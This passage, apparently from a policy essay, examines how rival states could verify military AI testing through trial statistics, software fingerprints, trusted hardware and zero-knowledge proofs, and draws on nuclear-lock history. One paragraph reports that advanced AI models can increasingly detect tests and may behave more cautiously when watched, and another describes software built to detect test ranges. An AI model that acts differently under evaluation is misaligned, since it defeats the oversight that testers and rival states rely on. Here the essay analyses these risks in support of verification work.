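The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose B ran 300 different scenarios ten times each, and the software nearly always gave the same answer when a scenario was repeated. B then has little more than 300 useful trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 100. Test conditions matter just as much. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in heavy rain, the record can rule out only failure rates in rain above about 1 in 10.

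To judge the number, A needs to know how B chose the trials and how many it ran in each kind of weather. This is some of the information B most wants to hide. B could agree with A on broad categories, such as "poor visibility", and publish a count for each. A would then learn how many trials B ran in poor visibility, but not whether the boats struggle in rain, fog or low sun.

B could also cheat by repeating the whole series until one has no failures, then publishing that one and deleting the others. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, each series of 3,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of having no failures. Over 14 series, the chance of at least one such result is about 51 per cent, and running those 42,000 trials in a simulator may cost very little. To rule this out, B would have to announce each series before starting it and report every result.

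### Why the result goes out of date

The limit applies only to the software version B tested. If a trial takes an hour, repeating the series after an update takes 125 days on one simulator or about four days on 30. Repeating it at sea, at ten trials a day, would take 300 days. A state that updates its boats' software every month can't repeat all the sea trials each time, so its testers must decide which old results still apply. A rival would have to trust their judgement or see what changed in the code.

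Test results also become less useful as the enemy adapts, because an enemy looks for conditions that the testers didn't expect and so left out of their trials. Once A's ships carry a new kind of decoy, B's failure rate against older decoys is of little use to anyone. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that the move from developmental to operational testing be gradual and repeated. That is good advice for the army that owns the weapon, but its rival would need a steady supply of new reports to stay informed.

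Some AI systems may behave differently in tests than in real use. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* reports that realistic "honeypots", tests that look like real use and tempt a model to misbehave, remain hard to build. They need constant updating, partly because advanced models can increasingly detect tests. If a decision-support model is more cautious whenever it detects a test, 3,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence of how it would advise in a crisis. This is a smaller worry for a simple program that labels ships in camera images.

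A state could also deliberately design a system to behave differently in tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A boat's software could detect from its coordinates that it was on a test range and switch to more careful rules.

AI agents complicate testing further because two trials of the same task may go quite differently. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that the properties of AI agents can violate. The trial-count calculation also relies on such an assumption, that the failure rate is the same in every trial.

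### Proving which software ran

A state can identify a piece of software by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. If B publishes the fingerprint before its trials, B can't later claim the results for a different version. Arms controllers have considered similar methods for decades. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) recounts that in 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed using such cryptographic commitments to declare and verify NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

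The fingerprint doesn't show that B ran the tests honestly. To address this, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read or alter. A developer loads its model and an auditor loads the tests. The hardware runs the tests on the model and signs a certificate of the result, and both the model and the test data stay confidential. In military use, A could supply secret tests that B couldn't rehearse, and A would never see B's software.

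*Beyond Training* (2026) rates a related method as "near-term" because cloud companies already have the hardware and mainly need to build it into their AI services. Rival armies have a harder problem, since each would have to trust the chip. Chinese and American officials would each worry about a hidden weakness in a chip from the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a design, so far schematic, for a gateway that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers so that both sides could check it later.

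Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics, rather than a trusted chip, to prove that a statement is true without revealing why. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses them to show that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the model's contents secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a secret model gets a claimed score on a stated set of test data. The test data are public in this design, so a state could train its model to do well on them.

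The most useful proof for a testing agreement might show that a system's failure rate is below an agreed limit without revealing the rate. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) presents a prototype of a similar proof, which shows that a model's average error on private data is below a threshold without revealing the error or the data. But the prototype used small networks that recognise handwritten digits or human movements, and a weapon's software may be far larger. The proof also can't show that the private data were realistic, so B could produce a valid proof using only easy cases, such as a thousand pictures of ferries in sunshine.

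*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method for verifying AI inference that takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes. It relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal calculations. It is less clear whether the method would catch a small, deliberate change that affects only rare situations, which is the kind of change a military rival would worry about.

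Another approach is to repeat some of the calculations and compare the answers. A cheat used to be able to blame any mismatch on tiny rounding differences between chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicted the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip from different generations, provided the checker knew the relevant settings. The paper was written with agreements between rival nations in mind. However, whoever repeats the calculations needs a copy of the model, so two armies would still need a place to run them that both trusted.

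All this work concerns computers in data centres or laboratories. A boat at sea is much harder to check, because B has to show that the software on board is the software it tested and that it won't be changed later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure device to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers putting such devices in military systems but calls the idea "quite speculative". One open question is whether arms control promises can be translated into rules that a device can check. B could also replace the chips as soon as a war began.

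A state can put far more resources into cheating than a company trying to mislead a customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that inspectors could visit data centres now, but that this takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. In the most demanding audits, inspectors would also visit at short notice, check the hardware and destroy sample chips to look inside them. The review cites an earlier judgement that such audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

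For now, a state could realistically offer a rival cryptographic hashes of the software it tested and perhaps a certified test run at a neutral site. It can't yet prove what software its deployed weapons are running.

### Nuclear locks

States have sometimes shared safety knowledge with an enemy without proof of how the enemy would use it. The best-known case concerns permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about American safeguards against unauthorised use, and officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

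Telling Moscow that such locks existed and why they were useful revealed very little about how to defeat them or how American warheads worked, and Soviet engineers could design their own. The Soviet Union did develop controls against unauthorised use, but it had its own reasons to keep its officers from launching weapons without permission, so it is hard to know how much American openness contributed.

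The United States was less willing to share details. When China asked for help with locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because the information could reveal too much about American weapon design. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear weapons, but not the locks themselves. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

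Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether states can share it. An engineer can explain a simple device in a conversation, but sharing a complicated one takes long practical cooperation, which requires more trust and exposes more secrets. The same is probably true of AI testing. American testers could tell Chinese testers to include unfamiliar decoys in their trials, or to keep some test images hidden from developers, without describing any American weapons. Helping them build a realistic simulator would reveal much more.

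Cooperation of this kind also depends on politics. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

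If a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, the state leading the race could also share other discoveries in return. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard can work where paying it would fail. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. If the leader sent money instead, the laggard would fall further behind every year until it was too weak to threaten a race, and the leader could then stop paying.

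When winning the race matters a lot, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is moderate. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win. If it is far behind, the leader has little to fear from it and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager find that neither state needs to monitor the other perfectly, which is encouraging because military software is hard to inspect.

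Testing methods would be a natural offer in such a bargain, because they could reduce the laggard's accidents without giving away the leader's best weapons. But a few lessons about decoys would hardly persuade a major power to give up a weapon it wanted, so the leader would probably have to add more valuable technology. Both states would also need a rough idea of the gap between them to judge whether the bargain was worth making. Even an exchange that started with testing could therefore require them to reveal something about their capabilities.
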